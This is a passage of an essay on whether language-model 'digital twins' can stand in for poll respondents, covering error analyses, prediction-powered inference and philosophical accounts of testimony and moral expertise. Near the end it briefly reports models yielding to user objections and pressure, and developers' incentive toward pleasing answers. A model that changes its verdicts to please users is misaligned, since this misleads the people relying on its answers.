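Morris, Leff and Enns found the opposite for political parties in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026). Their simulated Republicans were less conservative than real ones, and their simulated Democrats were less liberal. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole. They used THESEUS, a system they built for Verasight, which has the model give a probability for every option instead of taking one answer from each simulated person. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial reason to want silicon samples to fail, though it has published its questions and prompts.

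Morris and colleagues find it paradoxical that simulated Black voters, another group that mostly leans one way, did not drift towards an even split. The way they built the simulated people may explain the difference. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data, which record race but not party. They then used separate statistical models to assign each profile a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote, based on traits such as age, education and place. Suppose half the people with one set of traits are Republicans who voted for Trump and half are Democrats who voted for Harris. If the researchers assign party and vote independently, half of the simulated Republicans will have voted for Harris. Even a model that answered perfectly for these profiles would make Republicans look too moderate. Race comes directly from the census, so results by race wouldn't have this problem.

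That is only a guess about the cause, and it can't be the full explanation if language models also give cautious probabilities. Still, it means the errors by party aren't clear evidence of what the language model has learned.

### Questions that pollsters have already asked

THESEUS used GPT-5.4 and the answers of about 15,000 people in earlier Verasight surveys, though the model never saw their answers to the 16 test questions. For each question, the researchers averaged the errors across the answer options. If a poll finds 40% approval, 55% disapproval and 5% "don't know", and the simulation gives 43%, 52% and 5%, the errors are 3, 3 and 0, for an average of 2 points. Averaging can make a miss sound small. In this example, the simulation puts disapproval 9 points ahead of approval, when the poll found a gap of 15.

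| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 points |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 points |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of money | 4.6 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 points |
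| How much people have heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The errors at the top of the table are close to what a second poll of 1,000 people would show by chance. But the questions there are among those American pollsters ask most often, and a model's training text contains thousands of published results, usually broken down by party. Suppose that 90% of Republicans, 40% of independents and 5% of Democrats approve of the president, and that the groups make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the public. A model that has learned those three approval rates from published polls can give every simulated person the right probability of approving, and the total will be the correct 44.5%, but the model will only have reproduced the results it learned.

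On a new question, the model has no such figures to draw on and must work out an answer from whatever seems related. The strikes in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training, so the model had no information on how closely Americans had followed the news. (The question is also unusual, as it asks what people have heard rather than what they think.)

Memory doesn't explain everything, though. Pollsters have asked about statehood for Washington for years, and the simulation still missed by 8.8 points. It did much better on the immigration question, which described easier visas as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a fairly new phrase. Morris and colleagues put more weight on party. Someone's party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, so a model given these needs little other information about the person. They explain much less of the variation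 in opinion on budget trade-offs, on which many people have no settled view. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the questions that divide the parties most are also the ones pollsters ask most.

Earlier tests by the same team covered subjects further from party politics. They had GPT-5.2 answer 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other topics as each of 2,000 people, and the average error was 14.5 points. Their first test, with GPT-4o-mini, asked whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes. The simulation was wrong about which side was more popular and produced almost no "don't know" answers. For THESEUS, they told the model how often people say "don't know", suggesting 18 to 35% for obscure policies. Those rates may well be realistic, but the pollsters supplied that part of the result themselves.

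#### What helps and what doesn't

Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a survey of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error on an evenly split question from 2.2 points to 0.7, but simulated people all share the model's bias, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Combining GPT with Claude also left the overall error about the same, which suggests that the two models make similar mistakes.

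Giving every simulated person a summary of current news made most answers worse. The summary described national opinion, and the model treated this as an instruction, so everyone's answers converged on the national figure. Having the model reason step by step about each person reduced the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Adding a direct prediction also helped. The researchers asked the model to research each topic and estimate what percentage of the public would choose each option, then moved the persona answers halfway towards that estimate. The improvement was greatest on difficult questions about recent events. So a single well-informed estimate can add information that a thousand persona answers lack, although here the estimate had the advantage of new research. The combined result is also harder to describe as a survey, since half of it is a forecast.

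#### A test the model couldn't have remembered

An upcoming election is a good test of a model's predictive skill because the model can't have memorized the result. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, the same team had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate the vote in 14 competitive Senate races, using 1,000 personas per state. Verasight compared the estimates with early returns and with polling averages from the same day.

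| | Personas | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The difference is smaller than the company's headline suggests. The typical error is a root-mean-square error, so its square is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. Without the lean, the personas' error would have been √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, and the polls' error would have been about 5.1. Fourteen races are too few to show that a one-point gap is more than luck. But the polls did better without this correction, which no one could have made before the election.

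The personas erred most on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the groups whose next vote is hardest to infer from their last one. The team had also calibrated its profiles partly to the 2024 results, which left the simulation little way to reflect changes of opinion since then. The personas got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a survey of voters, but understated their size.

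#### When readers can't tell

In March 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that uses language models to simulate survey respondents, but the article didn't mention that the respondents were simulated.

The claim may well be true, since a model could have learned from earlier surveys that most people trust their doctors. But readers of the article would have taken it as new information about the public, when it was a prediction based partly on those surveys. If trust in doctors had collapsed the month before, a new survey would have detected it and the simulation probably wouldn't have. Articles like this one can also end up in the training text of later models, which would then learn a simulated percentage as though someone had measured it.

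### Correcting a model with a human sample

Even untrustworthy persona answers from a model can be useful if a researcher also asks some real people. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question for 10,000 profiles that are representative of the population, and 72% of its answers are yes. The researcher asks a random sample of 500 people the same question, and 61% say yes. When the model answers as those 500 people, 70% of its answers are yes. That is 9 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 9 points from the 72% and gets an estimate of 63% for the population.

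Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is

model's share over all profiles + (people's share − model's share for the same people)

or 72 + (61 − 70) = 63. It is right on average however bad the model is. If the model's answers average m over the whole population and people's answers average h, the first term averages m, the bracket averages h − m, and the sum averages h. This depends on the 500 being a random sample of the population that the profiles describe. If the pollster can't reach young men, the model won't fix that.

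Being right on average isn't enough, because a single estimate can still be far off. The same sum can be written as

61 + (72 − 70) = 63

Here the researcher starts with the survey's figure and uses the model only to adjust it. The model's answers suggest that the 500 people surveyed happened to be slightly less inclined to say yes than the population, so the researcher raises the figure by 2 points. This helps only if the model can predict which people are likely to say yes; otherwise the adjustment is noise.

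The researcher can therefore give the adjustment a weight w, which makes the estimate 61 + w × (72 − 70). With an unlimited number of profiles, its variance is

(σ_h² − 2wρσ_hσ_m + w²σ_m²)/n

where n is the number of people surveyed, σ_h and σ_m are the standard deviations of the people's and the model's answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and the model's answer for that person. The variance is smallest when w = ρσ_h/σ_m, and it is then

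σ_h²(1 − ρ²)/n

The survey alone has a variance of σ_h²/n, so with the best weight, surveying n people and using the model is as precise as surveying n/(1 − ρ²) people without it. The table shows this for 500 people, along with the result of the full adjustment (w = 1) when the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

| Correlation between model and person | Value of 500 people with the best weight | Value of 500 people with the full adjustment |
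|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 1,250 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the full adjustment is worse than ignoring the model, because it adds more noise than information. The best weight is then about 0.2, which makes the estimate in the example 61.4% instead of 63%. With 10,000 profiles, the estimate from the 500 people is as precise as one from about 520 people without the model, and an unlimited number of profiles would raise that only to 521.

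Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 for twins built from more than 500 answers per person. Adding twins like those to a survey of 500 people helps a researcher roughly as much as surveying another 21 people, and everyone must first answer a long questionnaire.

The method can do much better when models predict individuals well. If an election is evenly split and a model predicts 90% of votes correctly, as in Argyle and colleagues' test, the correlation is about 0.8, and a survey of 500 people becomes as precise as one of nearly 1,400. But a pollster who knows each person's party could make much the same adjustment without a language model. And if people haven't been asked a question yet, there are no human answers to correct the model with.

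## Whether a model's view can be taken as expert testimony

Many people who ask a model whether something is wrong want a good answer rather than a report of what most people would say. They may trust the model much as they would trust a doctor about a rash. If the model is some kind of expert, its moral view could be worth having even if it is a poor guide to public opinion.

### What testimony involves

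Philosophers call it *testimony* when someone comes to believe something because another person has said it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the basic act is asserting, which means putting a claim forward as true. A friend at the window who says "It's raining" is giving testimony, but an actor who says it on stage isn't, because the actor isn't claiming that it's raining.

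Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe a speaker. C. A. J. Coady treats testimony as an act in which someone with the relevant competence offers their word as evidence, and he defends a general trust in what other people tell us. As Goldman (2001) explains in *Experts*, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold the similar view that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Others think hearers need evidence that the speaker is reliable.

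Sanford Goldberg emphasises how much a hearer depends on the way the speaker formed the belief. If your friend misreads the timetable and tells you when the train leaves, your belief is badly founded too, though you did nothing wrong. Jennifer Lackey focuses on the reliability of the speaker's words rather than the speaker's beliefs. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches her class about evolution because the evidence supports it. Her pupils learn from her that humans evolved, even though she doesn't believe it.

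Lackey's example of the teacher helps the case for models, since it suggests that a source can pass on knowledge without believing what it says. But the teacher chose her lesson by looking at the evidence, and a parent or head teacher can ask her to justify it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) cites Coady, Goldberg and Lackey for the view that testimony ordinarily involves the speaker's responsibility for the claim as well as the hearer's trust.

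Even the most trusting accounts of testimony allow that learning more about a speaker can remove the reason to believe them. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. People who ask a model for its moral views can also learn a lot about how it produces them, so a general right to trust speakers doesn't settle whether they should believe the model.

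### Whether a model asserts anything

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three common arguments that chatbot output has no literal meaning. The first is that words refer to things through chains of use that link speakers to those things, and a program isn't part of such a chain in the right way. The second is that meaning depends on a speaker's intention to communicate, which a program lacks. The third concerns convention and choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, held that only something able to decide to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion.

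Other philosophers reject the conclusion, as the title of *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) indicates. But even if a chatbot's output is meaningful, it may not be testimony, which requires someone to vouch for the claim. The sentence "My brother is ill" is meaningful in a phrasebook, but the publisher isn't telling readers about a brother. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) holds that chatbots can't literally assert anything, although users treat their output as if they could.

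Mallory doesn't think these users are deluded. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory compares her to someone who cries when a character dies in a play. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

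Ruyant (2026), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also concludes that chatbot conversations are make-believe, but starts from how maps and scientific models work. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon however people use it, so using it to get around Brussels is a misuse. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of *appropriate* text, which the developers define when they filter the training data and reward some answers over others. The output is a prop that helps the user imagine how a conversation would go under the developers' norms. It can become a real statement if a person adopts it, as when a student hands it in as an essay.

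On this account, "I think pulling the lever is permissible" is a line that suits a character the developer designed. It would be evidence of what the developer considers a suitable answer, and of public opinion only to the extent that the developer's norms follow public opinion.

Ruyant's reasons for denying that models represent the world directly are not very strong. They include the fact that models learn from text instead of observations, and that their makers call them models of language. But an encyclopaedia compiled entirely from other books is still about the world. Ruyant also allows established use to help determine what something represents, and people now routinely use chatbots to look things up. Ruyant's account is more convincing for contested moral questions, where developers' written rules strongly influence whether the model gives a verdict.

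### Treating a model as an instrument

Make-believe can still produce knowledge. A pocket calculator doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, but people type in a sum, treat the display as an answer and learn the total. Mallory compares this to what we get from chatbots, which he calls *quasi-testimony*. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who says a thermometer answers questions about the temperature and is reliable if it would tend to answer them correctly. People can play the same kind of game with a Ouija board, but its answers aren't reliable in this way.

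If a model is an instrument, it needs only *calibration*, not beliefs, sincerity or responsibility. Calibration means comparing its readings with known values and correcting for any regular error. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is usable if its readers subtract two degrees. The likelihood ratio applies the same idea to a model's answers as evidence of opinion.

Treating a model's view as expert testimony seems the most useful of the available approaches, but the model's reliability is hard to check. Researchers can calibrate a model's statements about public opinion against polls, but they have no comparable list of correct answers to disputed moral questions. Comparing a model's verdicts with those of human annotators only shows how well the model measures the annotators' opinions, not whether those opinions are correct.

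Calibration can also go out of date, and Reynolds distinguishes two kinds of answerability that help show when. A model has *derivative answerability* when its training passes on the effects of writers correcting one another against the facts. This depends on what the corrections were for. Propagandists also revise their work, but to make it more persuasive, and training on propaganda passes on the effects of those revisions instead. A model has *live answerability* only if new errors can affect what it produces now.

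A model with a search tool can check public opinion by finding last week's poll. If it searches for whether pulling the lever in the trolley problem is permissible, it will find more arguments and opinions, but no record of the answer. Human raters can correct its moral verdicts, but they correct them towards what they approve of. The model may also give way when a user objects in conversation, as Claude Opus 4.1 did over moral realism, but this doesn't show that objections bring its answers closer to the truth.

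Reynolds concludes that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". One testable prediction of the framework is that search should help with questions that written records can answer but not with those that need a new measurement. Reynolds supports the framework with argument and proposes experiments to test its predictions, but does not yet report results from real systems.

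### Goldman's tests applied to a moral question

Goldman's paper is about how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to answer new questions about it. But he also allows a *weak* sense of the word, which covers people who know the evidence and which views others hold, even if their own answer to the main question is wrong.

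A leading model is an expert on the trolley problem in this weak sense, because it can explain why many philosophers distinguish between diverting a threat and using someone's body to stop it, and how others reply. It is harder to tell whether the model's own verdict deserves more trust than anyone else's. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to decide this about a person.

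#### Arguments

A layperson may be able to judge an expert's argument directly. This is often hard in science because the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. Moral arguments tend to be easier to judge, since anyone can consider whether five deaths are worse than one, or whether a man on a footbridge has a right not to be pushed. But if the argument convinces you, you believe the conclusion because of the argument and are no longer relying on the testimony of whoever produced it.

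Goldman alternatively suggests judging how well each expert argues. If one keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. He considers a quick, smooth reply a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give one too. A model almost always replies quickly and smoothly. It can usually also write a fluent defence of the opposite verdict if asked, so its fluency is hardly a reason to accept either one.

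#### Agreement among experts

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the view is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio for both of them believing H is the ratio for the first expert multiplied by

P(second believes H given first believes H and H is true) / P(second believes H given first believes H and H is false)

Suppose you initially give H a 50% chance of being true, and the first expert would have a 70% chance of believing H if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false. Learning that the expert believes H raises its probability to 70%.

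| Second expert | Agrees with the first if H is true | Agrees with the first if H is false | Probability of H after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms a view independently | 70% | 30% | 84% |
| Is influenced by the first but checks a little | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Often copies the first, without checking | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Goldman's example of the last row is a guru with devoted followers. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own testimony, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

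Models from different companies don't simply repeat one another, but they make many of the same mistakes. The clear moral cases that Machidon and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how much a second model adds. When one leading model gave the human majority's verdict, another did so about 95% of the time, and when one missed it, another also missed it about 61% of the time. A second model's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that most people share the verdict by 0.95/0.61, or about 1.6. An independent model of the same accuracy would multiply them by about 8. No such figures exist for whether the verdict is correct, because nobody can count how often two models are both wrong about morality itself.

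#### Appraisals and credentials

A layperson can take a degree as a sign that established experts have examined someone and approved. Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement, since examiners pass candidates who accept what the examiners regard as the basic facts and methods of the field. A model's closest equivalent to a degree is its score on tests of moral judgement, most of which measure whether it matches human verdicts on selected cases. A high score on these tests shows that the model agrees with the people who supplied the verdicts, so it is better evidence that the model is representative of them than that it knows more than they do.

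In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, ordinary readers rated GPT-4o's moral advice above Kwame Anthony Appiah's. The researchers rightly call this *perceived* expertise. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and the ratings measure something like reputation. The raters may have been responding to warmth or clear organisation, which post-training encourages.

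The ratings don't show that GPT-4o is representative either, because people can admire advice they would never have given. The same researchers found that people rated GPT models' moral justifications above those written by a representative sample of Americans. If the models had simply reproduced how Americans explain their moral views, people would have rated the two equally.

#### Interests and biases

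Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could happen without the scientists lying, since an interest in the outcome can affect which questions people ask and how they read the results.

A model has no career or income to protect, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) mentions freedom from economic pressure as an attraction of relying on AI. But the company that trains the model wants to keep customers and avoid controversy, so it has a reason to prefer answers that please the person asking, and mild answers to divisive questions. The company has a more direct stake in some topics, such as whether it is wrong to train AI on writers' work without paying them.

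Comparing models might expose a bias that only one company has, but not one that all the companies share. Goldman considers shared bias a bigger problem because laypeople find it so hard to detect. Human advisers have interests too, such as a newspaper columnist's need for readers. The test gives a reason for caution about particular questions, but it has little bearing on whether a model is right about the trolley problem.

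#### Track record

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be the best evidence of expertise available to a layperson. Laypeople can judge it without already knowing the right answers, because some claims that few people could make in advance are easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone in the year 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there that day will be able to see. Someone whose predictions keep coming true in this way must know something that other people don't.

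No later event can show whether a judgment about the footbridge case was right. The closest equivalent to a confirmed prediction might be a thinker who condemned slavery when most people around them accepted it. Giving that thinker credit assumes that later opinion was right, which few would dispute about slavery. Current models can't earn the same credit because they learned from text written after opinion had changed.

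A model can, however, build a track record on what people think. If it predicts that 60% of US adults will approve of something, a poll can show how close the prediction was, and a few hundred such comparisons would show how far to trust the model. Goldman's strongest test therefore works well for a model that reports opinion, although it hardly works for one that gives moral verdicts.

### How much weight to give a model's answer

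If a model did qualify as an authority on some subject, you might replace your own judgement with its answer, a policy that philosophers call *preemption*. The argument for preemption is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make the result less accurate. Lange rejects preemption for AI and defends a *total evidence* view, on which the model's answer is one reason to weigh along with your own.

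A simple calculation supports Lange. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 70% of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to the authority's. You are both right 63% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time, so when you agree, the shared answer is 95% likely to be correct. The authority alone is right 27% of the time and you alone are right 7% of the time, so when you disagree, the authority's answer is 79% likely to be correct. You should still side with the authority whenever you disagree, as defenders of preemption say. But if you ignored your own view, you would be 90% confident every time, which is too low when you agree and too high when you don't.

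Lange also lists four situations in which someone should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated error.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably hasn't considered.

Moral questions often meet all four conditions. No one has shown that a model is reliable about disputed moral truths, and retelling a conflict from another point of view can change the model's verdict. Philosophers disagree, so some of them will reject whatever the model says. Someone asking about a quarrel with their sister also knows far more about her than they can type. Lange thinks few current systems of any kind qualify for deference, and cites certain carefully tested medical imaging tools as coming close.

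Even if a user doesn't defer to a model, its answer could still be a small reason for a conclusion. But the user risks counting the same reason twice. A person who learned about the trolley problem in a seminar may find that a model agrees with them because both got the verdict from the same few articles. The calculation above assumed that the user's mistakes and the model's were unrelated. If the user and the model share a source, their agreement should raise the user's confidence by less than the calculation suggests, and perhaps not at all.

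### Accepting a model's word on some subjects only

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat chatbots as testifiers when it suits them. The paper distinguishes an *informant*, whom we can challenge and hold to what they have said, from a *mere source* of information, such as a thermometer. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. Yet when a model says it finds a problem interesting, the same people dismiss the statement on the grounds that machines have no inner states to report. Petruzella objects that this rejects a whole category of statements without looking at the evidence for any of them.

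A common reason for discounting what models say about their own feelings is that they learned to talk about feelings by copying human writing. Petruzella replies that they learned history from human writing too. A stronger reason for treating the two differently is that historical claims go back to people who investigated the past, whereas nothing in the training text was an investigation of the model's own states. Petruzella accepts this difference, but thinks we trust factual answers mainly because we can check them.

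A moral answer that a model gives in its own voice resembles both a statement of a historical date and a report of a feeling. It draws on centuries of human argument about right and wrong, much as a date draws on historians' work. But as with a report of a feeling, nobody can check it against an agreed result. "I think it's wrong" also claims both that the act is wrong and that the model has a view. Petruzella recommends treating affirmations and denials of inner states alike, since training shapes both. By that rule, a model's claim to have no moral opinions deserves no more automatic belief than a claim to have one.

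The charge of inconsistency is less convincing against someone who always treats a model as an instrument. They trust it on dates because people have checked its dates, and withhold judgement about its feelings and moral verdicts because no one has managed to check those. They can also argue with a chatbot without treating it as an informant, since typing an objection is often just a way to get a better answer. Petruzella acknowledges that some users do this consistently. The criticism applies to people who accept the moral verdicts they like and dismiss the rest as mere text prediction.

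### Moral deference between people

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should accept moral claims on trust, even from a human expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on testimony divide the debate into *pessimists*, who think there is something wrong with relying on another person's word about morality, and *optimists*, who think this is as acceptable as relying on testimony about other subjects.

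Suppose someone stops eating meat only because a trustworthy friend says that eating it is wrong. Alison Hills, a leading pessimist about moral testimony, accepts that this person may know that it is wrong. But she thinks they lack moral *understanding*, which would let them explain why it is wrong and work out what follows in other cases, such as whether they may eat oysters. Sarah McGrath has asked why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd when deferring to them on most other subjects doesn't. She has also pointed out that we have no independent way to check who the moral experts are, whereas we can check forecasters against the weather.

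Optimists such as Paulina Sliwa reply that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, and often should. Someone who suspects they are being unfair to their sister may be too involved to judge, and a friend can see the situation more clearly. This defence works only if the adviser doesn't share the asker's bias. Chatbots may not meet this condition, because they tend to offer sympathy unless told to pick a verdict.

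Hills's objection would apply even to a model that was always right. But a model's answer can include reasons, and a user who thinks them through may gain the moral understanding Hills has in mind. The objection doesn't apply to using a model to find out what other people think, because that doesn't require moral understanding.

If there are human experts on moral questions, philosophers who specialise in ethics are the obvious candidates. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy makes moral judgements more stable. They gave philosophers and other people similar dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and it influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a later study, asking philosophers to reflect carefully before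 answering didn't remove the effect.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi concludes more broadly that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices and that their word is a weak basis for an argument. This goes too far as a general rule, because a doctor whose diagnosis depends slightly on which symptom the patient mentions first may still be right far more often than the patient. We can count a doctor's correct diagnoses, but we have nothing equivalent to count for ethicists. The order effects therefore show that ethicists' judgements are unstable, but not whether those judgements are better than other people's.

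Agreeing with most philosophers on the footbridge case would make models moral experts only if philosophers were moral experts themselves and the models had learned their skill as well as their conclusions.

### Expert or reporter

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is wrong to read a partner's text messages, and it says yes. An *expert* who gave that answer would be making a claim about right and wrong, while a *reporter* would be making a claim about what people think, so they would have to respond to different evidence. If a good poll found that most US adults saw nothing wrong with reading the messages, the reporter would have to correct the answer, but the expert could reply that most US adults are mistaken. A decisive argument that reading the messages is harmless would require the expert to reconsider, but not the reporter.

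An answer in a model's own voice doesn't show which of these claims the model is making. Phrases like "this is generally considered a breach of trust" make it harder to tell, because they give a verdict in the wording of a report. Ruyant's account adds the possibility that the answer mainly expresses what the developer considers suitable. On easy questions, what most people think, what is right and what the developer considers suitable usually coincide, so a reader can go a long time without needing to distinguish them. The difference matters when most people are wrong or closely divided, or when the developer would prefer to stay out of the argument.

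Readers can learn more by asking the model what percentage of US adults would say that reading a partner's messages is wrong, and separately asking for the best arguments on each side. They can then check the percentage against a poll and judge the arguments for themselves. Showing the model a contrary poll to see whether it changes its answer is inconclusive, since models often give in to pressure of any kind.
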